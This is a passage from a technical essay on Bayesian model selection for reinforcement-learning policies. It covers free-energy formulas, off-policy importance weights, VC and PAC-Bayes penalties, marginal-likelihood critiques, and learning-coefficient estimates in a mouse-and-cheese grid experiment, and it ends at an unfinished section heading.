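Suppose a coin flipper recorded 100 trajectories, 55 on the left path and 45 on the right. If a policy goes left with probability s, each left trajectory has weight 2s and each right trajectory has weight 2(1 − s), so nG_n is 110 for "always left", 90 for "always right" and 100 for an even mix. With a uniform prior on s, the free energy is about 93, while the formula, taken at the even mix with λ = 0, gives 100. With 10,000 trajectories and a typical split of 5,050 to 4,950, the free energy is about 9,905 and the formula gives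 10,000. The error grows as √n, and the free energy is always below the formula's value because the posterior moves toward whichever path was recorded less often.

The corner policy in the cheese grid seems to have this freedom. When the cheese is below and to the right of the mouse, every shortest path to the top-left corner misses it, and all of these paths have the same regret. If the network can vary its mix of "up" and "left" in those states alone, the estimate changes while the true regret stays the same, which violates the condition. It is also doubtful that the corner policy is a local minimum, because if the network can shift a little probability towards a cheese in the next cell without changing anything else, that would lower the regret.

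The January 2026 version of the paper did not include this condition. Its theorem assumed only that optimal policies earn the optimal return on every run, yet the paper also applied the formula to suboptimal minima. The November version adds the variance condition and the change of baseline described earlier. Its acknowledgements credit Edmund Lau, lead author of the paper that introduced the local version of λ, with finding an error in the original assumption about optimal returns.

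These corrections make the theorem more credible but narrower. It is now well supported for optimal policies in deterministic tasks. For the simpler, worse policies, it supports the formula only case by case, and equally bad alternatives of the kind just described are common.

### How far noise moves the switch

The equation for n* uses the true regret gap, but the posterior depends on the empirical one. The empirical gap times n has mean nδG and a standard deviation proportional to √n. The complexity penalty grows only as log n, so the noise eventually exceeds it.

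In the ten-context problem, suppose the data collector picks A or B at random. The policy that is right in every context has zero empirical regret on every trajectory. "Always A" has a weighted regret of 2 whenever the tenth context comes up and the collector chose A, which happens in one trajectory out of twenty. Its total regret over n trajectories has mean 0.1n and standard deviation √(0.19n).

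| Trajectories | Average total regret of "always A" | Standard deviation | Extra complexity penalty of the ten-parameter class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| 279 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 27.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 13.8 | 39.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 138 | 80.8 |

At 279 trajectories, where the exact free energies cross, the standard deviation is 7.3. The difference between the free energies changes by about 0.068 per trajectory there, so an error of 7.3 moves the switch roughly 108 trajectories earlier or later. The noise also varies with n, and after accounting for this, a record one standard deviation from the average switches at about 180 or about 400 trajectories. A learner needs nearly 500 trajectories to be 95% sure that the ten-parameter class has taken over.

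The noise outgrows the penalty somewhere above 10,000 trajectories, but by then the regret term is far larger than both, so the noise no longer affects the outcome. The noise does affect the outcome when two suboptimal policies have equal regret. Suppose each is wrong in one context out of ten, but in a different context. The difference between their totals has a standard deviation of √(0.4n), or 63 after 10,000 trajectories. If their λ values differ by 1, the formula gives the simpler policy a lead of only 9.2. Which policy the posterior favors then depends on chance, and collecting more data makes simplicity matter less. Two optimal policies in a deterministic task have no such noise, so the preference for the simpler one is reliable.

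### How often small samples select the wrong model

Katakami, Kashiwamura and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscopic Bayesian Inference by Solvable Models*, studied the same problem in a case simple enough to solve. They compare a line through the origin, y = ax, with a line that has an intercept, y = ax + b, when the data have normally distributed noise of known variance σ². They show that the difference between the two free energies depends on the data only through the estimated intercept b̂. Once N, the number of data points, is large enough for the edges of the prior not to matter, the difference is

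F(without intercept) − F(with intercept) = Nb̂²/(2σ²) − ½ log(2N/(πσ²)) − log ξ

where the prior on b is uniform from −ξ to ξ. The first term is the gain in fit, and the rest is the penalty for the extra parameter, with the ½ log N that Schwarz's criterion would give.

They drew 100,000 samples of each size, N = 5, 100 and 1,000, with σ² = 1. When the true intercept was 1, the method often chose the wrong model at N = 5, but almost never at 100 or 1,000. When the true intercept was 0, it chose the wrong model less often as N grew, but still made some errors at 1,000. Their formula gives the following error rates if the prior runs from −10 to 10.

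| Data points | True intercept 1 | True intercept 0.5 | True intercept 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 90% | 1.6% |
| 100 | about 0 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.09% |

Selection errors disappear much faster when the intercept is real than when it isn't. If it is real, the gain in fit from including it grows in proportion to N, and errors soon become negligible. If it isn't, only the penalty guards against including it. The penalty grows as ½ log N, and the error rate falls roughly as 1/√N. Katakami and colleagues also varied the noise and found that selection tends to fail where N and σ² are of similar size.

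A "wrong" choice here means a model other than the one that produced the data, though such a model is not always worse to use. Leaving out an intercept of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the average squared error, while estimating it from five points adds 0.20, so the choice hardly matters at N = 5. If the intercept is 1, leaving it out adds 1, while estimating it still adds 0.20. The larger model is clearly better in that case, but the free energy selects it less than half the time.

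The regression problem is also easier than policy selection in one respect. If the true intercept is 0, the gain in fit comes only from noise, and its size stays the same as N grows because both models contain the same best line. But when two policies are equally bad in different ways, the noise in the comparison between them can grow with N.

### Importance weights in long episodes

These calculations used short episodes, where importance weights are small. A trajectory's weight is a product with one factor per step, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose the data collector goes left with probability 0.8 at each step and the candidate with probability 0.9. The weights average 1 at any length, but their mean square is 1.0625 for one step, 3.4 for 20 steps and 429 for 100 steps. The usual rule divides the number of trajectories by the mean square of the weights,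 so 1,000 episodes of 100 steps are equivalent to about two episodes from the candidate itself.

Large action sets cause the same problem in a single step. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) considers recommendation systems that choose among up to a million items. Most items rarely or never appear in the logs for a given kind of user, so the weight on a recorded choice can be enormous and the estimate very noisy.

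The theorem of Elliott and colleagues requires the weights to be bounded, but the bound can be huge. A mouse in one corner of their grid needs 20 moves to reach a cheese in the opposite corner. If the data came from a mouse that picks each move at random from four directions, any particular sequence of 20 moves has a probability of 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. A candidate policy that always makes those moves gives that trajectory a weight of about a trillion. The theorem still holds, but its limiting result may only become accurate when n is far larger than is practical.

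Such a candidate will almost certainly not match any trajectory in the record. Its weights are then all zero, and so is its empirical regret, the same as for a perfect policy. With 10,000 random trajectories per record, about one record in a hundred million contains the matching sequence. If that sequence misses the cheese, the estimate on that record is about a hundred million times the true regret. The estimator is unbiased because these rare, huge estimates balance the zeros. But when a learner has only one record, nearly every fixed sequence of moves, even one that walks into walls, gets an empirical regret of zero.

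In 2015, Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims called this problem propensity overfitting. The learner lowers its score by avoiding the recorded trajectories, whether or not it has found better ones. Short episodes have few possible trajectories, so a policy is unlikely to avoid all the recorded ones once there are many. In the two-move example, "always right" has zero empirical regret on 24% of records with five trajectories, but on fewer than one in a million records with 50. Long episodes have so many possible trajectories that most policies avoid the recorded ones, so a complexity penalty offers little protection.

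Empirical regret also cannot distinguish between candidate policies if an optimal policy collected all the data in a deterministic task. Every recorded regret is then zero, so every candidate has an empirical regret of zero, whatever it does. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the collecting policies to converge to a policy that is suboptimal and gives every trajectory some probability. A softmax network always meets the second requirement, but successful training brings the collecting policies ever closer to violating the first.

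Swaminathan and Joachims proposed dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. A policy that gives every recorded trajectory zero probability then gets an undefined estimate, 0/0, rather than a perfect score. In the example of the two bad paths, the normalized estimate is 1 for every mix that gives the recorded paths some probability, so the spurious preference disappears. However, the normalized estimate is slightly biased. It is also no longer an average with one separate term per trajectory, so neither the coherence argument for the Gibbs posterior nor the proof of the free energy formula applies directly.

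Another remedy, capping the weights, reduces the noise. But when regrets are never negative, it also makes unfamiliar policies look even better, because it shrinks the largest penalties. Aouali combines a smoother way of damping the weights with pessimism, which judges a policy by a cautious bound on its value, so a policy far from the data needs a higher estimated value to be selected. He also finds that with very many actions, the main obstacle is often optimizing the objective rather than estimating it accurately. His results are for problems with one step per episode.

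The most direct solution is to collect new data from the candidate policy, which makes every importance weight equal to 1. Elliott and colleagues do this when they estimate λ, drawing new trajectories from the current policy at each step of the sampler because this is usually less noisy. This avoids the problem with importance weights, but their results do not show how the posterior behaves when a learner has only a fixed dataset.

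## Penalties derived from bounds on regret

A learner can also penalize a class of policies using a theoretical bound on how far the highest estimated performance in the class can exceed that policy's true performance. The learner subtracts this penalty from the estimate before comparing classes.

### A bound for the best-looking policy

Economists developed this approach for deciding who should receive a treatment, such as a place on a training program. Each trajectory is one person, and the observation is that person's characteristics. The action is to treat or not, and the reward is an outcome such as later earnings. In 2018, Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov analysed a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated average outcome in a class. The learner divides each recorded outcome by the probability of the treatment the person received. They call this empirical welfare maximization.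 It is the one-step version of minimizing an importance-weighted empirical regret.

Their bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, V. A class shatters a set of people if its policies can produce every possible division of them into treated and untreated. V is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. The two blanket policies, "treat everybody" and "treat nobody", have V = 1, because neither can treat one of two people and leave out the other. Policies that treat either everyone above a cutoff on one characteristic or everyone below it have V = 2. A class that allows a free choice in each of ten contexts has V = 10.

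Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, state the result as

expected regret ≤ C × (M/κ) × √(V/n)

where n is the number of people in the data, M is the width of the range of possible outcomes, κ is the smallest probability with which anyone received either option, and C is a constant. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy in the class. The bound holds in every environment that respects M and κ. Kitagawa and Tetenov also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the characteristics vary enough and n is large, every method has some environment in which its expected regret is at least a constant times M√((V − 1)/n).

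A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the population has V equal groups, with n/V recorded people in each, and each person provides an estimate of the treatment's advantage with a standard deviation of 1. The learner rarely gets the advantage's sign wrong if the true advantage in every group is large, and a wrong sign adds little regret if the advantage is tiny. Expected regret is greatest when the advantage is about 0.75√(V/n). The learner then chooses wrongly in 23% of groups, and its expected regret is 0.17√(V/n).

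The advertising example, with a hundred kinds of visitor, comes close to this worst case at 1,800 trajectories. Each kind then has 18 recorded showings, and the difference of 0.2 between the click rates is about 0.87 standard errors. The worst-case calculation gives a regret of 0.039, and the unrestricted learner's regret was 0.040. At 4,000 trajectories the worst case is 0.026 but the learner's regret was 0.020, because the click rates stay the same while the hardest environment changes with n.

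Guarantees that hold in every environment can be very pessimistic. Some policy classes shatter sets of any size, so their V is infinite. For these, Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound rules out any guaranteed rate if the characteristics are continuous and nothing else restricts the environment. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that, in such a setting, ignoring the data and assigning treatment by coin flip minimizes the worst-case regret at every sample size.

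### Penalized welfare maximization

The bound suggests a way to choose between classes. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider a sequence of classes, usually of increasing complexity, and split the regret of the best-looking policy in class k into two parts:

- The *estimation error* is the best achievable welfare in the class minus the welfare of the policy chosen. It usually grows with k.
- The *approximation error* is the best achievable welfare overall minus the best in the class. It usually shrinks as k grows.

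Their rule, penalized welfare maximization, first finds the policy with the highest estimated welfare in each class. It then selects the class with the highest value of

estimated welfare − C_n(k) − √(k/n)

The penalty C_n(k) stands in for the amount by which the estimate overstates the chosen policy's welfare. An ideal penalty would equal this overstatement, but computing it would require knowing the policy's true welfare. The theory only requires that the overstatement rarely exceeds the penalty by much. The small term √(k/n) matters when there are infinitely many classes, and the learner can drop it when there are finitely many.

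One choice of C_n(k) is the Rademacher penalty, which measures how well a class can fit noise. The learner gives each person's estimated treatment effect a random sign, finds the highest apparent welfare that any policy in the class achieves, and doubles the average of that maximum over many draws of the signs. In the ten-context problem, if a coin flip chose the recorded actions, the penalty is about 1.13/√n for the two blanket policies and 3.57/√n for a free choice in each context. The second penalty is √10 times the first, as the VC dimensions would suggest.

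Every draw of signs requires a new search through the class, which is often too slow. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan therefore use a holdout penalty, which is the fitted policy's estimated welfare on the data used to fit it minus its estimated welfare on the rest. Apart from the small extra term, the rule then selects the class whose policy does best on the held-out data. They fit on three quarters of the sample because they found that accurate fitting matters more than accurate testing. Neither penalty requires knowing V.

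Their main theorem is an oracle inequality, so called because it compares the learner with one who knew in advance which class to use:

expected regret ≤ min over k of [average C_n(k) + approximation error + √(k/n)] + a constant/√n

The learner thus gets nearly the best available balance of the two errors without knowing either. But the constant in the last term is large. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, treatment is assigned by coin flip and a quarter of the data is held out, the formula gives about 9.9/√n for that term alone, which stays above 0.1 until the sample reaches roughly 9,900 people. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how regret shrinks than of how large it is in a modest sample.

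They also ran a simulation with five characteristics. Two determined how much a person gained from treatment, two changed the outcome equally with or without treatment, and one was irrelevant. The policies set a cutoff on each characteristic they used, and the learner had to decide how many to use. Compared with fitting cutoffs on all five, telling the learner to use two lowered regret by 6% on average across sample sizes, and penalized welfare maximization lowered it by 4%. Penalized welfare maximization therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction while fitting on fewer data, though the possible reduction was small.

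The application uses data from the Job Training Partnership Act study, a US experiment that randomized which applicants could receive job-training services over 18 months. The outcome is earnings in the 30 months after assignment, and the policy can use the previous year's earnings and years of education. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan require that if the policy admits an applicant, it also admits anyone with no more education and no higher earnings. They argue that a program favoring educated or well-paid applicants might be politically impossible.

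This class has infinite V if both characteristics are continuous. Any number of applicants can be lined up so that each has more education and lower earnings than the last. The requirement doesn't restrict any pair of them, so for every subset of these applicants, some policy in the class treats exactly that subset. The learner therefore works with five simpler classes, from a single straight boundary between admitted and rejected applicants to a separate earnings cutoff for every year of education. It selected the second class, whose boundary has one bend. The application shows that the method gives a plausible intermediate answer, but it can't show that the answer is right because nobody knows the best policy for this population.

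The two errors also determine how the chosen complexity should grow with the data. With T straight pieces in the boundary, the approximation error is at most of order 1/T and the estimation error is at most of order √(T/n). They balance when T is proportional to n^(1/3), which gives a regret bound of order n^(−1/3). Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove a bound of only order n^(−1/4) for a learner that searches the whole class without a penalty. They do not claim that either rate is the best possible, so the better guarantee with a penalty may not mean lower actual regret.

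### PAC-Bayes bounds and the free energy

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that draws its policy from a distribution ρ over the parameters. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". The penalty is the KL divergence of ρ from a prior φ fixed before the data arrive. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, give a general form. For independent trajectories whose weighted regrets lie between 0 and K, it becomes

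E_ρ[G] ≤ E_ρ[G_n] + (KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)) / (nβ) + βK²/8

where E_ρ is the average over policies drawn from ρ. For any β chosen in advance, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every ρ at once, including one chosen after seeing the data.

The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any function f of the parameters:

E_ρ[f] ≤ KL(ρ‖φ) + log E_φ[exp(f)]

Let f = nβ(G − G_n), the scaled amount by which a policy's true regret G exceeds its empirical regret G_n. For any fixed policy, the average of exp(f) over possible records is at most exp(nβ²K²/8), by a standard inequality for bounded variables. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Combining these, taking logarithms and dividing by nβ gives the bound.

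Which ρ makes the bound smallest? Only two terms depend on ρ, and multiplying them by nβ gives nβE_ρ[G_n] + KL(ρ‖φ), the sum that the Gibbs posterior minimizes. To see why, write p = φ exp(−nβG_n)/Z for the Gibbs posterior. Then

log(ρ/φ) = log(ρ/p) + log(p/φ) = log(ρ/p) − nβG_n − log Z

Averaging over ρ and rearranging gives

nβE_ρ[G_n] + KL(ρ‖φ) = KL(ρ‖p) − log Z

The KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when ρ = p, so the minimum is −log Z, the free energy F. The bound for a policy drawn from the Gibbs posterior becomes

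E_p[G] ≤ (F + log(1/δ)) / (nβ) + βK²/8

For the same β and K, the class with the lower free energy has the better guarantee. This is a reason to prefer a low free energy even if exp(−regret) is not treated as a likelihood.

The guarantee is loose, however. In the ten-context problem, K = 2 when a coin flip chose the recorded actions. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 trajectories and the free energy computed from the true regret, β = 1 gives a bound of 0.55 for the ten-parameter class, while the true average regret is 0.01. The lowest bound is 0.26, at β = 0.22, but this β raises the true average regret to 0.045. With 100,000 trajectories, the lowest bound is 0.035, at β = 0.03. The β that gives the lowest bound falls roughly as 1/√n, because the term βK²/8 would otherwise not shrink as n grows.

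### A PAC-Bayes bound as a training objective

Zitouni and colleagues extend the bound to the steps within an episode, where each state depends on the last. For long episodes their result is

true return ≥ estimated return − R_max × √(τ(KL(ρ‖φ) + log(√2/δ)) / (n(1 − γ²)))

where both returns are averages over ρ, R_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer affects where the agent is. They report that the data requirement of an earlier PAC-Bayes bound grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, while theirs grows as 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 those factors are 100 million and 100.

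The proof has a gap when the data come from a policy other than the one being judged. It assumes that changing the last step of an episode can change the estimate by only a small, heavily discounted amount. But the last action also affects the importance weight of the whole trajectory, which multiplies the rewards from every earlier step. Zitouni and colleagues assume that weighted rewards are bounded, which does not remove this effect. They also show that capping large weights makes the bound more cautious, but their program instead rescales the weights, which can raise small ones, so that argument does not apply to it. The bound is better supported when the policy being judged collected the data.

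PB-SAC adds the bound to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method for training a policy together with a network that estimates the value of actions. It keeps a normal distribution over the policy's weights, centered on the current policy. Every 20,000 steps, it collects 100 new trajectories of up to 500 steps and adjusts the distribution to improve the bound. It then pauses policy training while the value network adapts to 256 policies sampled from the new distribution. Without this pause, performance dropped after each adjustment and then recovered.

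Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC for a million steps on four simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its returns were competitive with SAC's on all four, and the guaranteed return rose as the policies improved. On HalfCheetah, the guarantee became informative within 100,000 steps. In a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC did better than SAC and eventually overtook PBAC, an exploration method that also uses PAC-Bayes bounds.

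The guarantee depends heavily on the mixing time τ, which the program must estimate. With 100 trajectories, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted return is about 99. If the KL divergence is 100, the formula subtracts 7 from the estimated return when τ = 1. When τ = 1,000, it subtracts 227, which is more than the highest possible return, so the guarantee is no longer useful. Zitouni and colleagues found the guarantee still meaningful on HalfCheetah with τ set to 1,000. By this formula, that requires a small KL divergence.

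PB-SAC keeps the divergence small by repeatedly moving the prior towards the current policy. Its penalty therefore measures how far the weights have moved recently, and a complicated policy close to the previous one incurs only a small penalty. With a fixed prior, the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior is roughly λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, so the penalty increases with complexity as measured by λ. The experiments show that a PAC-Bayes penalty is practical in deep reinforcement learning, but they do not test whether it leads to simpler policies.

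### How the required data grow as the gap shrinks

The VC penalty and the free energy give similar answers in the ten-context problem and very different ones when the regret gap is small. Take a penalty of exactly √(V/n), with V = 1 for the blanket policies and V = 10 for a free choice in each context. The preference switches when the difference between the penalties equals the regret gap:

(√10 − 1)/√n = δG, or n = (2.16/δG)²

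The next table compares this with the leading-order evidence formula, n/log n = 9/δG.

| Regret gap | Switch with penalty √(V/n) | Switch by the leading-order evidence formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 468 | 571 |
| 0.05 | 1,870 | 1,290 |
| 0.01 | 46,800 | 8,100 |
| 0.001 | 4.7 million | 104,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the data needed under the VC penalty but only slightly more than doubles it under the evidence formula. The exact free energies behave much like the formula. They cross at 279 trajectories when the gap is 0.1. Halving the loss from a mistake in the tenth context halves the gap and moves the crossing to 711 trajectories.

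Doubling the constant in front of the square root doubles the penalty and quadruples every entry in the first column. The Rademacher penalty has a constant of 1.13 here, which puts the switch near 595 for a gap of 0.1. Choosing the class with the lower PAC-Bayes bound, using the best β for each class, delays the switch to about 2,450.

Guarantees in reinforcement learning usually have the square-root rate. Steier (2025) surveys work from 2018 to 2025 in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and finds that nearly every result requires data in proportion to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best policy. For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the best worst-case rate is SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Steier adds that results tailored to one environment can require far less data when the best policy is well separated from the others.

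The rates differ partly because the bounds cover every environment, including those whose treatment effects are just too small to detect at the current n, while the evidence formula describes a single environment as n grows. The formula also assumes that the noise in comparing two policies shrinks as their regrets approach each other.

The assumption that the variance of the per-trajectory difference between two policies is at most C times their regret gap δG matters most when the gap is small. When the assumption holds, the gap can be distinguished from noise after about C/δG trajectories. It usually holds for log-likelihoods when the model contains the true distribution. If the variance stays near 1 however small the gap is, as it can when transitions are random, this takes about 1/δG² trajectories.

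Suppose the standard deviation of that difference is 1 and the gap is 0.001. The evidence formula puts the switch at 104,000 trajectories, where the total regrets differ by 104 on average, with a standard deviation of 322, and the learner is about equally likely to select either class. It needs about 3 million trajectories to have a 95% chance of selecting the better class, much closer to the 4.7 million from the VC penalty. A low n* can therefore mean that the learner starts to switch before it has enough data to switch reliably.

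The term βK²/8 in a PAC-Bayes bound accounts for such noise, and the β that minimizes the bound shrinks as data accumulate. If β falls as 1/√n, the regret term nβδG grows only as √n, so halving the gap requires at least four times as much data. The same free energy can give either rate, depending on whether β stays fixed.

The ten-context problem is at the other extreme. Its costs have no noise, so a single recorded mistake in a context reveals the right action there. If a coin flip chose the recorded actions, a learner that minimizes empirical regret separately in each context and breaks ties at random has an average regret of 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ after n trajectories. From 32 trajectories on, that is below 0.1, the lowest regret of any blanket policy. Every penalty considered here delays the switch from a blanket policy to separate choices for hundreds of trajectories beyond that point.

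### Whether the evidence picks the better performer

Part of this delay comes from what the free energy measures. Use the true regret and set β = 1, so that F(n) = −log ∫ exp(−nG(w)) φ(w) dw. Differentiating with respect to n gives

dF/dn = ∫ G(w) exp(−nG(w)) φ(w) dw / Z = the average regret of a draw from the posterior at n

Since F(0) = 0, the free energy is the posterior's average regret accumulated from 0 to n. The regret that matters for deploying a policy is that of the next draw, which is the slope of F at n. The free energy also counts the regret from every earlier stage, including the start, when a flexible class has high regret because almost nothing has been learned.

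| Trajectories | Regret of a draw, context-free | Regret of a draw, ten-parameter | Accumulated, context-free | Accumulated, ten-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.418 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.281 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 90 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 13.3 | 22.0 |
| 150 | 0.107 | 0.067 | 19.8 | 27.1 |
| 279 | 0.104 | 0.036 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Draws from the two posteriors become equally good at about 90 trajectories. By then the ten-parameter class has accumulated 8.7 more regret than the context-free class, and it doesn't make up the difference until 279 trajectories. When the evidence for the two classes is finally equal, draws from the context-free class have almost three times the regret of draws from the ten-parameter class.

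*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection for ordinary statistical models. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each data point after learning from the earlier ones. The last terms show how well the trained model predicts new data, but the first terms count just as much and mostly reflect the prior. A model with a broad prior can start badly, learn quickly and end up predicting better than another model, yet have a lower marginal likelihood. The paper reports that the marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with the performance of trained neural networks across architectures.

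They also show that maximizing the marginal likelihood can overfit. A model whose prior is concentrated on one overfitted solution receives almost no complexity penalty, so its marginal likelihood is very high. The same problem arises in policy selection when a class is built after seeing the data to contain only the policy with the lowest empirical regret. PAC-Bayes bounds rule this out by requiring a prior that does not depend on the data used in the bound.

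Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a conditional marginal likelihood that leaves out the terms for the early data points, and find that it tracks performance on new data better. For policies, the equivalent is F(n) − F(m), the regret accumulated after the first m trajectories. Leaving out the first half of the data moves the switch in the ten-context problem from 279 to about 124.

Leaving out the first half weakens the preference for the simpler of two classes that perform equally well. The full free energy favors the simpler class by δλ log n, which grows without limit. Without the first half, the lead is δλ log 2 at every n, or odds of only two to one when δλ = 1. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this strength of the full version, which can, for example, recover the true dimension of data from a linear subspace, where cross-validation tends to be cumbersome and inaccurate.

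One of their objections matters less for policies. The marginal likelihood reflects how well individual draws from the posterior fit on average, so it omits the benefit of averaging predictions over many draws, which can be better than a typical draw's. But if an agent draws one policy for each episode, its expected regret is exactly the average over the draws, so the free energy omits no such benefit.

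In 1992, MacKay argued that when the evidence correlates poorly with performance, the models under consideration are probably inadequate and researchers should search more widely for others. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a wider search can easily lead to overfitting, since the new candidates may include models tailored to the data.

A better defense is that accumulated regret is sometimes the right thing to minimize. If an agent has to act from the first episode, drawing a new policy from the posterior each time, early mistakes add as much to its total regret as late ones. The free energy is then roughly the total regret so far, and the class with the lower free energy would have lost less. Those early losses are irrelevant for an agent that learns from a fixed record and acts only afterwards.

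Elliott and colleagues use the free energy to predict where the posterior concentrates, which need not be on the policy that performs best. With 200 trajectories in the ten-context problem, the posterior odds favor the context-free class by 130 to 1. Draws from that class have an average regret of 0.105, compared with 0.050 for draws from the ten-parameter class. A learner that follows the posterior would therefore nearly always use a policy with about twice the regret it could have had from the same data.

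## What trained agents show

Deep reinforcement learning uses gradient training, which adjusts one set of parameters in small steps along a noisy estimate of the regret's slope instead of sampling policies from a Gibbs posterior. The free energy formula therefore describes trained agents only if gradient training tends to produce policies similar to those with high posterior probability. The cheese grid provides the most direct evidence, because the regret of each policy is known exactly and researchers have estimated λ throughout training.

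### The cheese grid and its policies

The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. In each episode, the cheese starts in a random position with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the top-left corner otherwise. With discount factor γ, reaching the cheese on step T gives a return of γ^(T−1).

Elliott and colleagues use a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It receives the grid as a small picture and outputs a probability for each move. They train it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed it. Each parameter update uses 9,600 new rollouts of up to 64 steps. A full run has 8,138 updates and takes about three hours on one graphics card.

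Training starts from random movement and soon reaches the first of three policies, on which it can stay for a long time before changing quickly to another:

- The *up-or-left policy* moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the mouse and the cheese are.
- The *en-route policy* takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if it can.
- The *cheese policy* takes a shortest path to the cheese.

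The rules of the grid determine what exact versions of these policies earn. The table uses γ = 0.98.

| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese placed at random | Regret at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | 0.768 | 0.073 | 0.513 |
| En-route | 0.836 | 0.260 | 0.373 |
| Cheese | 0.836 | 0.882 | 0 |

The sequence depends on α. At α = 0 the cheese is always in the corner, so nothing in training favors the cheese policy over the en-route policy. At α = 1 the corner has no special value, and training does not stop at either of the first two policies. Elliott and colleagues count a policy as present when its distance from the exact version is below 15% of the maximum. By this rule, 23 of their 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 visited all three policies.

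Skipping is more common in other settings. In the companion paper on susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues trained 104 networks at α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and 25 of them went from the up-or-left policy to the cheese policy without passing through the en-route policy. A few runs in the original study also passed through a policy that was optimal only when the mouse was on one side of the cheese.

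### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume of good parameters directly in a network with about 197,000 weights. The estimator instead uses a consequence of the free energy formula: near a minimum w₀, parameters drawn from the Gibbs posterior have an average excess regret of about λ/(nβ). For G = w², for example, the posterior is a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), which gives λ = 1/2. Rearranging gives the estimate

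λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of the sampled parameters − regret of w₀)

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the parameters down the estimated slope of the regret, pulls them back a little towards w₀ and adds random noise. The January version of the paper lists five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 starting positions per step. Each chain takes about an hour, so estimating λ at a single point in training takes more computing time than the whole training run.

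If the pull towards w₀ is strong and nβ is small, the samples stay so close to w₀ that noise swamps the difference in regret. A small nβ can also cause drift towards generic policies. This is a bigger problem here than in supervised learning, where the usual loss has no upper limit and so still distinguishes bad parameters from worse ones. Elliott and colleagues also note that a sampler with a constant step size is probably biased, by an unknown amount.

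Across the 25 runs, the average λ̂ was 28.4 for the up-or-left policy, 126.2 for the en-route policy and 328.7 for the cheese policy. During training, regret falls and λ̂ rises in sharp steps, a pattern called "opposing staircases".

With nβ at 1,000, it is easy to convert the estimates back into regret.

| Policy | λ̂ | Average excess regret of the samples | Share of the policy's return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
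| Up-or-left | 28.4 | 0.028 | 8% |
| En-route | 126.2 | 0.126 | 26% |
| Cheese | 328.7 | 0.329 | 38% |

Some of the rise in λ̂ occurs because low-return policies have little return to lose when noise disturbs their weights. But the fraction of the return lost also rises, so the better policies are more sensitive to this noise.

The last row shows that a typical sample near the cheese policy has a regret of about 0.33, nearly as high as the en-route policy's 0.37. The learning coefficient applies in the limit of zero tolerance, and these samples are far from that limit. So the estimates are useful for comparing how well policies withstand the same disturbance, but less trustworthy as values of λ in the free energy formula.

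### What changed after January

In the January version, the averages from 23 runs at α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975 were 30.9, 106.8 and 561.5, with spreads of 3.4, 16.2 and 40.5. Unlike the revised network, the network in that version also received the mouse's previous move as an input. The first two averages are close to the new ones, but the third is 70% higher than its replacement. The order of the three policies therefore seems reliable, but the size of the gap between the second and third depends heavily on the set-up.

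The January abstract also claimed that λ̂ detects transitions even on states where the policies have identical regret. To test this, the researchers estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the en-route and cheese policies are both optimal. The estimates averaged 102.5 and 245.7, respectively, with spreads of 34.1 and 149.2. The difference in averages across 23 runs is probably real, but the spreads are so wide that an estimate from one run often could not identify the policy.

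The revised version reduces this claim to a remark in an appendix that the transition is "frequently visible" as a spike or a sudden change of slope, and that these estimates vary much more than the ordinary ones. The weaker claim still means that networks with the same behaviour on those states can differ in λ. However, the transition is also visible in regret over all episodes, which it lowers by 0.37 at α = 0.6.

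In January the paper also said that its results confirmed three predictions. The first was that the posterior itself switches between policies as data accumulate. The experiments do not test this. They follow gradient training and sample only near the network that training has reached, so they never compare the posterior weight of two separate regions.

### The predicted dataset size

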